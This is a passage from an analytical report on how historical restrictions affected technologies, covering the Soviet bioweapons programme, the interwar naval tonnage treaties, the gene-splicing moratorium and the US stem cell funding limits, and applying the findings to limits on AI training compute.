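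Ovchinnikov's timing was good because biology was changing quickly. Alexander Baev, another leading Soviet biologist, recalled becoming interested in genetics before the first gene-splicing experiments of 1972 and 1973. A 1969 paper in *Nature* caught his attention, as did news that the US Congress had given geneticists $10 million. His recollection is a fairly clear example of a signal effect, but the signal came from American spending rather than American restraint.

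In 1974 the Soviet leadership also issued a decree to promote biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, uses the treaty did not restrict. This suggests that the new biology would have attracted money even without a weapons ban, although civilian laboratories provided cover for military ones.

#### Disbelief and deception

Soviet biological weapons scientists had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was still making such weapons too. Some found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former US weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial, but the Soviet programme was already expanding by then.

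Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the US programme had ended. But military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for their favourite projects. The claim that the United States was cheating could therefore have influenced some of the people who approved the expansion, while others found it convenient.

The US government had made the claim more plausible. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army misled Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether US intelligence had been too clever.

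The false reports came at the right time to influence the Soviet decision, but there is no direct evidence that they did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their book and thought it might have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision. He had interviewed Soviet officials and senior scientists, and he found no reference to the deception in Central Committee documents. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a choice made in 1971.

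#### The chance to gain an advantage

If the United States really had stopped, the Soviet Union could hope to be the only superpower with biological weapons. University of Maryland slides on the programme's history (2013) list this among the likely motives. It is the explanation in which American restraint most directly caused Soviet growth. Zilinskas also thinks the General Staff valued weapons that its enemies wouldn't know to defend against.

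The military doesn't seem to have been well prepared to use such an advantage. The defence ministry was unenthusiastic about the new programme and partly kept to its old techniques. The aircraft that would have carried the weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the likely targets were in Europe and China. Carus finds it hard to believe that such a large programme had such limited military capabilities. Historians may have missed some of the weapons, but a programme that scientists and officials expanded for their own reasons could also have grown large without adding much military capability.

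A Soviet leader could not have believed both that the United States was still making biological weapons and that the Soviet Union would be alone in having them, though different officials may have held each view. In any case, the Soviet leadership favoured expansion both before Nixon's announcement and just after the United States had given up its biological weapons. Garthoff found an archive reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match the US programme, which was then still active.

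Advances in biology, promoted by ambitious scientists, explain the timing of the Soviet programme better than the American renunciation of biological weapons does. The renunciation may have made the programme more attractive, but the existing evidence can't show by how much.

### What the treaty changed

The treaty is even less likely than the renunciation to have caused the expansion, because countries signed it later. Soviet leaders could have expected it, since they accepted the idea of a treaty the same year they approved the new programme. But if they had only been rushing to finish before the ban, the work should have slowed after 1975, and the government issued further decrees supporting it in 1981 and 1985.

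The treaty helped to hide the programme. As a signatory, the Soviet Union could appear to have given up biological weapons. When the United States complained about a suspicious 1979 outbreak of disease near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the treaty. Western intelligence agencies did not know the programme's scale until Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times as large as they had estimated.

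Concealing the programme also meant that the Soviet Union had to run civilian projects as cover and could not deter anyone with weapons it denied having. These burdens were a friction effect of the treaty, though evidently too small to stop the programme.

A stronger treaty might have done more. According to the Maryland slides, the lack of verification allowed a state to cheat successfully for 18 years. The naval treaties between the world wars capped quantities of ships, which rivals could see and count. Biological weapons work was much easier to hide in institutes that also had civilian uses. A ban on large AI training runs would have a similar weakness if nobody could inspect data centres.

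The best evidence that inspection would have mattered is that in November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying the Soviet Union's biological weapons, because negotiations on a separate chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors visiting Soviet sites. It planned to finish within about 18 months, but the defence ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and destruction apparently began only in 1989. Advanced research continued throughout. Even so, the prospect of inspections led Soviet leaders to plan cuts they had not made in eleven years under an unverified ban. It may not have been the only reason, since Mikhail Gorbachev was also negotiating large reductions in other weapons at the time.

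From 1995 to 2001, negotiators tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft.

### The programmes that ended

The United States destroyed its stocks by 1972, with journalists watching, and began to convert its laboratories to cancer research. This shows that a government can close a biological weapons programme, but it is little evidence that a treaty can make one do so, because both the US and British programmes ended before the convention existed. Nixon's government had concluded that the weapons had little military value, so it gave up less than a government that still wanted them would have. The treaty may have helped to keep both programmes closed, since restarting either would have broken international law.

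The Soviet programme ended much later and less completely. In January 1990, Soviet officials argued about how much to admit, according to internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). The foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of Soviet denials, and the foreign ministry backed down. In May the US and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest based on Pasechnik's information, but Soviet ministers kept denying everything.

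Western experts first visited some of the sites in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme existed in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. More than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left, and US and European aid helped convert many of its institutes to civilian work. But Russia never opened its three main military laboratories, and Leitenberg could not tell in 2014 whether offensive work had continued there.

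The treaty gave the United States and Britain legal grounds for their protests, but the protests achieved little until a defector provided details and the Soviet state was falling apart. Even then, outsiders could confirm an end to the work only at the institutes they could enter.

### When worry attracts attention

Soviet leaders had known about biological weapons for more than forty years, so neither Nixon's announcement nor the treaty could have introduced them to the idea. The attention argument applies better to people who had not seriously considered the weapons before.

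The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), Japan learned from the protocol that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and developed its own as a result. If so, the ban drew a government's attention to an obscure technology. But the paper mentions the case only briefly, and a programme that began after the protocol was not necessarily caused by it. The Soviet Union started its programme three years after the protocol, and historians explain that decision by its experience of epidemics during the civil war and its existing work on chemical weapons.

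The evidence about al-Qaeda is more direct. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in an internal memo that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. He was writing to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent this explanation. The memo describes an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Lewis and colleagues likewise attribute the start of al-Qaeda's programme to American concern about bioterrorism.

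Al-Qaeda recruited a few people with scientific training and began to set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, but the US-led invasion in late 2001 disrupted the work. There is no public evidence that the group ever had a usable biological weapon. In an earlier book, reviewed in Issues in Science and Technology, Leitenberg concluded that state programmes were a greater threat than bioterrorism.

Al-Zawahiri was reacting to worries expressed in public, not to a law or treaty, so the memo supports the attention argument but doesn't show that rules themselves attract interest. Al-Qaeda's failure also shows that attention can achieve little without money and expertise, which the governments and companies that could build frontier AI already have.

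## Naval arms limits between the world wars

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their warships by weight. That treaty and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 halted an expensive race to build battleships and lasted until the end of 1936. The Washington treaty is probably the closest historical parallel to a limit on compute, because it restricted a physical input that officials could express as a single number.

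The official treaty text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (H.M. Stationery Office, 1924), limits the size of individual ships and, for the most important types, each fleet's total tonnage. Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers were faster than battleships but usually had thinner armour.

| Type of ship | Limit on each ship | Fleet total: US / Britain / Japan |
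|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 525,000 / 525,000 / 315,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 135,000 / 135,000 / 81,000 tons |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | None until 1930 |

The Washington Treaty limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3, and allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, it barred all five countries from starting new capital ships for ten years. The London Treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended this ban to the end of 1936. It also capped the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

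### The ships that navies gave up

The friction effect was unusually direct, because the negotiators listed the ships to be scrapped by name. At the opening of the conference, US secretary of state Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the United States give up 846,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 583,000 and Japan 449,000, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The Americans eventually gave up 771,000 tons, consisting of 15 old ships and 13 unfinished ones. One unfinished battleship, the *Washington*, was already afloat, and the navy sank it as a target in 1924. The other twelve were roughly comparable in size to Britain's 41,200-ton *Hood*, so together they would have weighed almost as much as the entire battle fleet the United States could keep.

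Some of these ships might never have been finished even without the treaty. Bruce Berkowitz, who has studied arms control, thinks the treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have prevented a battleship race. The historian John Maurer disagrees in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Before the conference, the US Navy's senior advisers insisted on completing their programme, and Britain was resigned to building 8 to 12 new capital ships in response. President Harding privately wanted six battlecruisers and hoped Congress would support a larger navy if other countries refused his offer. Three American battleships were within about 18 months of completion.

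Maurer also accepts that all three governments wanted relief from the cost. They might well have trimmed their plans without a treaty, but it is hard to believe they would have stopped almost completely.

Historians at the U.S. Navy write that the scrapping met the politicians' goal of saving money. The amount saved depends on how many ships the governments would otherwise have finished, so any total would be partly a guess. The navies then competed in building cruisers, but Maurer judges that this cost much less than a battleship race would have. He also thinks the timing of the conference was fortunate. A year later, seven more American ships would probably have been over half complete, and politicians would have found them harder to give up.

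### Building up to the limit

Until 1930, a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked if none exceeded 10,000 tons. A smaller cruiser risked meeting a larger one with bigger guns, so 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns quickly became the standard design. The previous American class had weighed about 7,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Costlow (2022) concludes in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms control typically moves competition into areas it doesn't cover.

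The *Pensacola*, one of the first two American cruisers designed under the treaty, had to fit its guns, engines and armour within the 10,000-ton limit. The designers chose ten 8-inch guns and engines of 107,000 horsepower, for a speed of 32.5 knots, compared with 21 knots for the *Washington*. That left little weight for armour. Another cruiser's 8-inch shells could easily have disabled the *Pensacola*'s turrets, which had at most 2.5 inches of armour, compared with 18 inches on the front of the *Washington*'s.

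High speed also required a long, narrow hull. The bow was too narrow for a three-gun turret, so the designers put a two-gun turret there and mounted the heavier three-gun turret above and behind it. With so much weight high up, the ship rolled badly. The designers had also saved more weight than they needed to. The finished ship weighed 9,100 tons, so they could have added 900 tons of armour, and later American cruisers had better protection.

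The treaty's definition of weight, "standard displacement", left out fuel and spare boiler water, so a navy could give a ship a longer range without using up its tonnage allowance. Fully loaded, the *Pensacola* weighed 11,512 tons.

In 1930 the London Treaty closed a gap in the rules by capping cruisers with 8-inch guns separately from those with guns of about 6 inches. Designers in Japan and the United States then moved to the next most powerful ship the rules allowed, a large cruiser with fifteen of the smaller guns.

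### Aircraft carriers

The conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation's *When Naval Limits Increased Military Power* claims that the Washington Treaty strengthened navies by leading them to build aircraft carriers instead of battleships. Some military historians agree, at least in part. Pearlman (2010), reviewing John Kuehn's book *Agents of Innovation*, accepts Kuehn's argument that the treaty left the US Navy stronger by 1941 even though it froze battleship construction.

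The treaty encouraged countries to build aircraft carriers. Each country could convert two hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*. The negotiators wrote this exception into the treaty themselves, "in order to effect economy", though the U.S. Navy's historians suggest that the conversions were an unintended result of the scrapping rules.

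But navies would have built carriers without the treaty. Britain had completed one before the end of the First World War, Japan was building one, and the United States was converting a coal ship. The negotiators classed these early carriers as "experimental" and let navies replace them at any age, so they must have expected better ones. Carriers eventually became more dangerous than battleships because aircraft could fly further with heavier bombs, and the treaty did nothing to improve aircraft. Merchant shipping also provided a market for better ship engines.

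In some ways the treaty held carriers back. After building the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the United States had 69,000 tons of its carrier allowance left. The navy planned to divide this among five ships of 13,800 tons each, but the first of them, the *Ranger*, proved too small.

Navies probably got large carriers a few years earlier because the treaty left them with spare hulls and kept them from spending the money on battleships. It is hard to be more precise because every leading navy had signed, leaving no unrestricted navy for comparison.

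### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, was much harsher. It limited new German armoured ships to 10,000 tons. German designers responded with the *Deutschland*, the first "pocket battleship", which had six 11-inch guns, diesel engines for long range and a largely welded hull to save weight. Germany had not signed the Washington Treaty, so the 8-inch limit on cruiser guns did not apply. The *Deutschland* could outgun any cruiser and outrun nearly every ship that outgunned it, and France designed a fast new battleship to counter it. But welding didn't save enough weight to keep any of the three pocket battleships under 10,000 tons, so their power came partly from breaking the treaty limit.

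A better-known claim is that Versailles led to the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, because it restricted heavy guns but did not mention rockets. Germany ended the war with some 5,000 heavy guns, and the treaty left its army 204 field guns and 84 light howitzers, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Destruction of Heavy Weaponry after the Signing of the Treaty*. Dornberger, who had run the army's rocket programme, supports the claim in *The German V-2* (1963), recalling that Germany was looking for a superior new weapon that Versailles did not prohibit.

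The historian Michael Neufeld considers this a myth. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), he accepts that an army hampered by Versailles took an interest in exotic weapons, but calls the treaty's omission of rockets "unimportant". The army's early plans support him. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a British history of the programme, the army hoped to make up for its shortage of artillery, but Colonel Karl Becker, who started the research, first wanted long-range rockets to deliver poison gas. Versailles also banned Germany from making poison gas, so Becker can hardly have chosen rockets because they were legal.

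The timing also weakens the claim. The army began to investigate rockets in 1929, ten years after Versailles, and when serious testing began in 1932 the core team was four men. Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in 1935. Dornberger did not set the requirements for the V-2 until March 1936, when he asked for twice the range of the longest-range gun of the First World War and 100 times the explosive. His research station later employed about 17,000 people. Most of the spending therefore came when Germany was free to build heavy guns again. Dornberger thought the time was ripe for rockets because engineers in several countries were already working on them.

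The Treaty of Versailles may have helped Germany's rocket programme get started, but it explains little of the programme's growth. Even a little help could have mattered in the long run, since Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward intercontinental missiles and space launchers by as much as a decade. However, the V-2 was a poor substitute for artillery, and Neufeld thinks Germany would have done better to invest in conventional aircraft.

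### Cheating and collapse

Navies could count each other's ships but could not easily check their displacement. Governments had to report the dimensions and displacement of new capital ships and carriers, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors. When Italy's cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, British officials discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Japan declared its *Mogami* cruisers at 8,500 tons, far below their real weight, and designed them so that it could later fit 8-inch guns.

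The United States also stretched the rules. It left about 3,000 tons out of the official weight of both the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, using an allowance meant for protecting existing ships against bombs and torpedoes. According to Maurer, British officials also complained that American improvements to old battleships broke the treaty.

This cheating made individual ships better, but no country secretly built an extra battleship while the treaty was in force. The Soviet Union, by contrast, later hid an entire biological weapons programme.

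Japan ended the Washington Treaty legally, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. In 1935 Britain began to set aside the Versailles limits by agreeing that Germany could have a fleet 35% as large as Britain's. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a second London Treaty. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships and lowered the limit on their guns to 14 inches, but allowed larger guns if any of the Washington powers did not join. Japan did not, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

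The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* treats this as a warning that one country can leave an agreement and build what it likes while its former partners still follow the rules. But the partners soon loosened those rules. The United States switched to 16-inch guns, and in 1938 the remaining members raised the tonnage limit. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its next five battleships because changing them would have caused a delay. Goldstein and Maurer make a more serious charge in their introduction, that the treaties contributed to the slow pace of British and American rearmament in the 1930s.

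Heninger could not find reliable figures for the growth of whole fleets after the treaties lapsed, but the size of the largest ships shows no sign of an overhang, meaning a return to the old growth trend. The largest ships grew from about 18,000 tons with Britain's *Dreadnought* in 1906 to 41,000 tons with the *Hood* in 1920, or 6% a year. At that rate, capital ships would have passed 100,000 tons in the mid-1930s, but the *Yamato*, which entered service in 1941, was far smaller. Docks and canals would probably have prevented such growth anyway. In 1921 Britain's senior admiral, David Beatty, worried that a halt would run down the shipyards and make catching up harder.

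### Tonnage and training compute

Tonnage and training compute are both rough proxies for power, which is harder to measure, and designers can exploit how either is defined. Fuel didn't count towards a ship's tonnage, and a limit on a model's initial training would likewise miss the compute that developers use to refine or run it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that later compute to be a source of substantial danger. The history of the cruisers also suggests that developers would build many models just below a threshold, although the incentive is weaker where crossing it brings only extra duties, as in the EU.

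Small training runs are much easier to hide than battleships, which took years to build in a few large shipyards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that cites the Washington list of named ships, would require monitoring of training runs that use 10^22 FLOP or more. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could complete the smallest of these runs in about a week. The largest runs are harder to hide because they need whole data centres.

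Efficiency gains also erode a compute limit faster than a tonnage limit. Fifteen years of design work did not make a 10,000-ton cruiser the equal of a 35,000-ton battleship. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as is usually estimated, training runs could make up a gap of that size in little more than a year. US chip controls, however, provide more direct evidence of how AI researchers respond to scarce compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) recommends a mechanism for updating any threshold. The Washington negotiators planned a conference on technical developments after eight years, which would be far too late for AI.

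*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which compute keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that cheats needs to reach the frozen frontier. In one example, cooperation can last about 19 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. The naval limits could last much longer, partly because a secret battleship would have taken years to finish.

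The most important difference between warships and AI models is that models are easy to copy. A navy that wanted a second *Hood* needed another 41,200 tons of steel, guns and machinery, and a spy who stole the plans would still have needed a shipyard. A developer that has trained a model, or a thief who has stolen it, can copy the file at almost no cost and run as many copies as their chips allow. Limiting only individual training runs is therefore like limiting each battleship to 35,000 tons without limiting the size of the fleet. The closest equivalent to a fleet limit would be a cap on all the AI chips a country or company may own, because every copy needs chips to run on.

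## Limits on gene-splicing and embryonic stem cell research

The naval treaties limited finished weapons, but governments and scientists have also restricted research. In 1974 biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells because obtaining the cells destroys embryos. Both fields grew quickly afterward, and some people think the restrictions helped.

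### The gene-splicing moratorium

Gene-splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, joins DNA from different organisms and copies it inside a living cell, usually a bacterium. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed using it to mass-produce human hormones, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). Two years later another Stanford student, Janet Mertz, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of her teachers on a summer course objected that the bacteria might spread cancer, and she gave up the experiment. In 1973 her colleague John Morrow, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, copied animal DNA in bacteria, which made both the dangers and the commercial uses seem much closer.

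Paul Berg, who ran the laboratory where Mertz and Morrow worked, published a letter with several colleagues in July 1974 asking scientists to suspend the riskiest experiments. Time's contemporary report *DOOMSDAY* lists these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant. Everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, although nobody could have checked the Soviet Union's secret weapons laboratories.

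In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and concluded that gene-splicing research should continue under strict safety rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, issued guidelines based largely on their discussions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, rated from P1 to P4, or strains of microbes unlikely to spread to people. The government later relaxed these rules, and by the early 1980s the national debate seemed settled, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025).

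The moratorium itself lasted about seven months, roughly as long as the six-month AI pause that people discussed in 2023, and it did not restrict most biological research.

### Delay, reassurance or no effect

The clearest delays were local. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked why anyone would build one in such a densely populated place. The city council announced a three-month moratorium while a panel of residents studied the risks. It allowed the work to resume only in February 1977, under standards that Time described as slightly stricter than the NIH's. Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, a young professor, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor because of the controversy, but still went on to develop important techniques for isolating genes.

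There is little sign that the rules delayed the industry. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, the same year the NIH issued its guidelines. The company produced synthetic insulin in 1978 and won approval for a human growth hormone in 1985, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation.

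Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that useful products took longer to arrive than scientists at the meeting had predicted. He says this was because genes were harder to manipulate than expected. As an organiser of the moratorium, he had some reason to play down any harm it did. But the NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, so they can't easily explain why commercial products were late.

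The rules did hinder some researchers. Yi describes how scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them during a race to clone the insulin gene, which they would have had little reason to do if obeying them had been no burden. The moratorium also made it harder to settle who had invented what, because some scientists had stopped their experiments while others had not needed to.

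It is hard to argue that the restriction attracted the money. Lobban had the idea of manufacturing hormones five years before the moratorium, and Yi traces the growth of commercial ambitions to Morrow's 1973 experiment. The publicity may have introduced some investors to gene-splicing, but it did not convince all of them. According to Genentech's *Our Founders*, Boyer and Swanson met scepticism from universities and businesses.

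#### Calming a fear that scientists had raised

Berg defends the moratorium on different grounds, arguing that scientists won the public's trust by pointing out the risks themselves, and that this helped them avoid restrictive national laws. In 1977 Time magazine expected Congress to pass such a law, covering all researchers, including those in industry, but Congress never did.

If Berg is right, the moratorium caused a short delay and prevented a longer one. However, the public might have worried less about gene-splicing if leading biologists had not announced that it could be dangerous. According to Scheffler, Asilomar was partly responsible for the unpredictable public concern that companies later faced. The moratorium was a signal, probably more to politicians and neighbours than to investors, and it encouraged some of them to demand more rules. By 2004 Berg accepted that the scientists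 who saw no danger had been right, since hundreds of millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health.

Scheffler argues that Cambridge's rules then helped the industry grow there. Venture capitalists would pay for exciting research, but a bank lending for a factory wanted to know whether the city would still allow it to operate in ten years. Clear safety rules made that easier to predict. In 1982, for example, a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink while the company was negotiating to grow them in batches 100 times larger than the city allowed. Biogen's president sampled water from the sewers and answered officials' questions, but the company stayed in Cambridge.

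Companies' behaviour supports Scheffler's argument. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) reports that Cambridge once left the safety rules out of its published bylaws by mistake, which made them inactive, and that Biogen asked the city to put them back. Left-wing activists and populist politicians were the first to demand local rules, but later property developers and the industry association requested them. About ninety communities around Boston had adopted such rules by 2024.

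This is good evidence that companies preferred clear rules to none once residents were worried, but weaker evidence that the rules made the industry larger than it would have been without the controversy. Boston also had Harvard and MIT, whose professors founded some of the companies. A large industry also grew in California, where some companies chose their locations to avoid regulation.

### The limit on stem cell funding

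Embryonic stem cells can multiply indefinitely and turn into any type of cell in the body, so researchers hope to use them to replace damaged tissue. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from the company Geron because since 1995 Congress had prohibited federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos.

The Clinton administration decided that this law still allowed the NIH to fund work on cells that others had extracted. The NIH invited proposals in August 2000, but the new Bush administration put them on hold. On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise that surprised most observers. The government would fund research on existing collections of cells, called cell lines, but not on new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new lines.

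Bush's policy was therefore both a restriction and the field's first federal funding. Many scientists considered it a restriction because they had expected more, and because mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, making them unsuitable for treating patients. Privately funded work on newer lines had to be kept physically separate from federally funded research. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute complained of having to raise funds and set up a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field," he said.

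### How much research the United States lost

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to estimate how much research American scientists would have done without the limit. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH report published two months before Bush's announcement. For each year up to 2007, they counted how many new papers cited these 16, and whether the new papers came from the United States or elsewhere.

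A falling American share could mean other countries were getting better at biology. To allow for this, the researchers did the same count for RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998 and both were equally fashionable, but the funding limit didn't affect RNA interference. Its techniques were also so different that stem cell researchers were unlikely to switch to it.

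Suppose that American and foreign scientists each published 100 stem cell papers a year before the limit, and that foreign output then doubled while American output stayed at 100. If both groups' output on RNA interference doubled, the method would give an American shortfall of 50% in stem cell research.

| Period | US shortfall in stem cell research |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
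| 2004–2007 | 29% |
| 2007 alone | Too small to tell from zero |

The shortfall started too early for Bush's announcement to have caused all of it. Furman and his co-authors estimate that a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper, so most papers published in 2001 must have come from projects begun before August. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers. If so, part of the shortfall came from uncertainty about future rules rather than from the rules themselves.

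The estimates also compare the United States with other countries, so they would exaggerate the American loss if the limit had led foreign scientists to do more stem cell research. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. In the same analysis, stem cell research worldwide did not grow significantly faster or slower than research on RNA interference.

#### Studies that found no overall loss

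*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), by contrast, concluded that the limit had no significant effect on total American research. American scientists contributed 34% of the 1,847 papers it found on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. The American share was also 34% for papers on RNA interference, and 29% for those on other stem cells. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) also found that the American contribution stayed high throughout the decade.

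These results conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 papers on the subject appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early shortfall would barely change the American share of papers over the whole period. Vakili and colleagues also noticed that the United States lagged at first. The remaining difference comes partly from how the research is defined. Löser has argued that American research seems to decline when counting papers that cite Thomson's discovery, but not when counting papers that create or use the cells.

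The limit had its clearest effect on the research it targeted, the creation of new cell lines. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) sorted 993 papers by subject. The American share of research on creating new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while China, South Korea and Britain increased theirs. Over the same years, the American share of research on how stem cells turn into other cells rose from 25% to 32%. Only 94 of the papers were about creating cell lines, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the pattern is what one would expect if the limit redirected research, since the government would still pay for work on how existing lines developed.

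### California's three billion dollars

In November 2004 California voters approved Proposition 71, which committed $3 billion of state money to stem cell research. *The academic biomedical workforce is aging and it will affect academic funding*, an opinionated Science 2.0 critique of research spending, attributes the vote to political opposition to Bush's policy. Several other states, including New Jersey, Connecticut and Illinois, also approved funding.

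Proposition 71 is the best candidate for a signal effect in either field, because it offered far more than the federal government seemed to be withholding. Its $3 billion would be $300 million a year even if spread over ten years. The NIH spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005 and $88 million in 2008. It would probably have spent more without the limit, but hardly enough to match California. California voters were never asked to fund RNA interference, which was equally promising but had no trouble getting federal grants.

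However, Californians already had reason to think stem cells were important before Bush announced his policy. Scientists had been promoting the cells' medical potential since 1998, *Science* had hailed their discovery as a breakthrough in January 1999, and private money had paid for that discovery. In 2001 people learned that the federal government would not fund much of the work. The vote looks more like an unusually generous replacement for the missing money than the result of a new belief in the technology. California also had strong universities and a biotechnology industry that could expect to benefit.

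State funding came too late to start the American recovery, which Furman and colleagues date to 2004. New Jersey was the first state to pay for research projects, in December 2005, and even in 2007 states had awarded only a small part of their approved funding as research grants. The funding mattered more later. According to Vakili and colleagues, states that funded the research early and states that never did followed similar trends until about 2007. After that, the number of papers rose quickly in the early-funding states and fell in those that never funded the research.

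Some foreign scientists also saw an opportunity. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people said regenerative medicine, which uses cells to repair the body, was a good field to enter because the United States was holding back. They had learned that a strong competitor was partly absent, which is different from learning that a technology matters. Their interest does not seem to have changed policy much. Furman and colleagues found that few countries radically changed their rules in response to the American limit, and foreign funding remained small even by American standards.

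### Reprogrammed adult cells

In August 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University announced that his laboratory had turned mouse skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. He did the same with human cells in November 2007, and Thomson's team announced a similar result on the same day. These reprogrammed cells, known as induced pluripotent stem cells, can be made without embryos. According to BioEdge's *A Nobel Prize for ethics?*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu praised Yamanaka for moving research onto a path "acceptable for all".

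Bush's policy can't have led Yamanaka to begin this work. Yamanaka (2012), in *The Winding Road to Pluripotency*, recalls choosing the goal when he set up his own laboratory in December 1999, more than a year before Bush took office. He wanted to avoid using embryos and to prevent patients' immune systems from rejecting transplanted cells, a problem that would have existed even if nobody had objected to embryo research. His laboratory was small, so he preferred not to compete with famous ones that were trying to turn embryonic cells into other types.

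Japan's restrictions may still have influenced Yamanaka. He remembers research on human embryonic stem cells as a "distant and forbidden world" because he was not allowed to use them there. At most, this is evidence that a ban in one country, together with a widely shared ethical concern, made an alternative more attractive.

A stricter worldwide ban could have delayed the alternative, iPS cells. Yamanaka (2009), in *Ekiden to iPS Cells*, stresses that his team relied on many earlier studies of mouse and human embryonic stem cells. By 2004 the team had collected 24 genes that might reprogram a cell, some from its own work on mouse embryonic cells and some from other groups. No single gene reprogrammed the cells, but all 24 together did, and the team then narrowed them down to four.

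The American limit might have affected how many scientists adopted the method. *Obtaining Consent for Future Research with Induced Pluripotent Cells* (Aalto-Setälä, Conklin and Lo, 2009) notes that the government did not restrict funding for reprogrammed cells, so American laboratories that switched to these cells could avoid the expense of separate facilities. But the method was also popular in countries without such a limit, because it was simple and produced cells that matched the patient.

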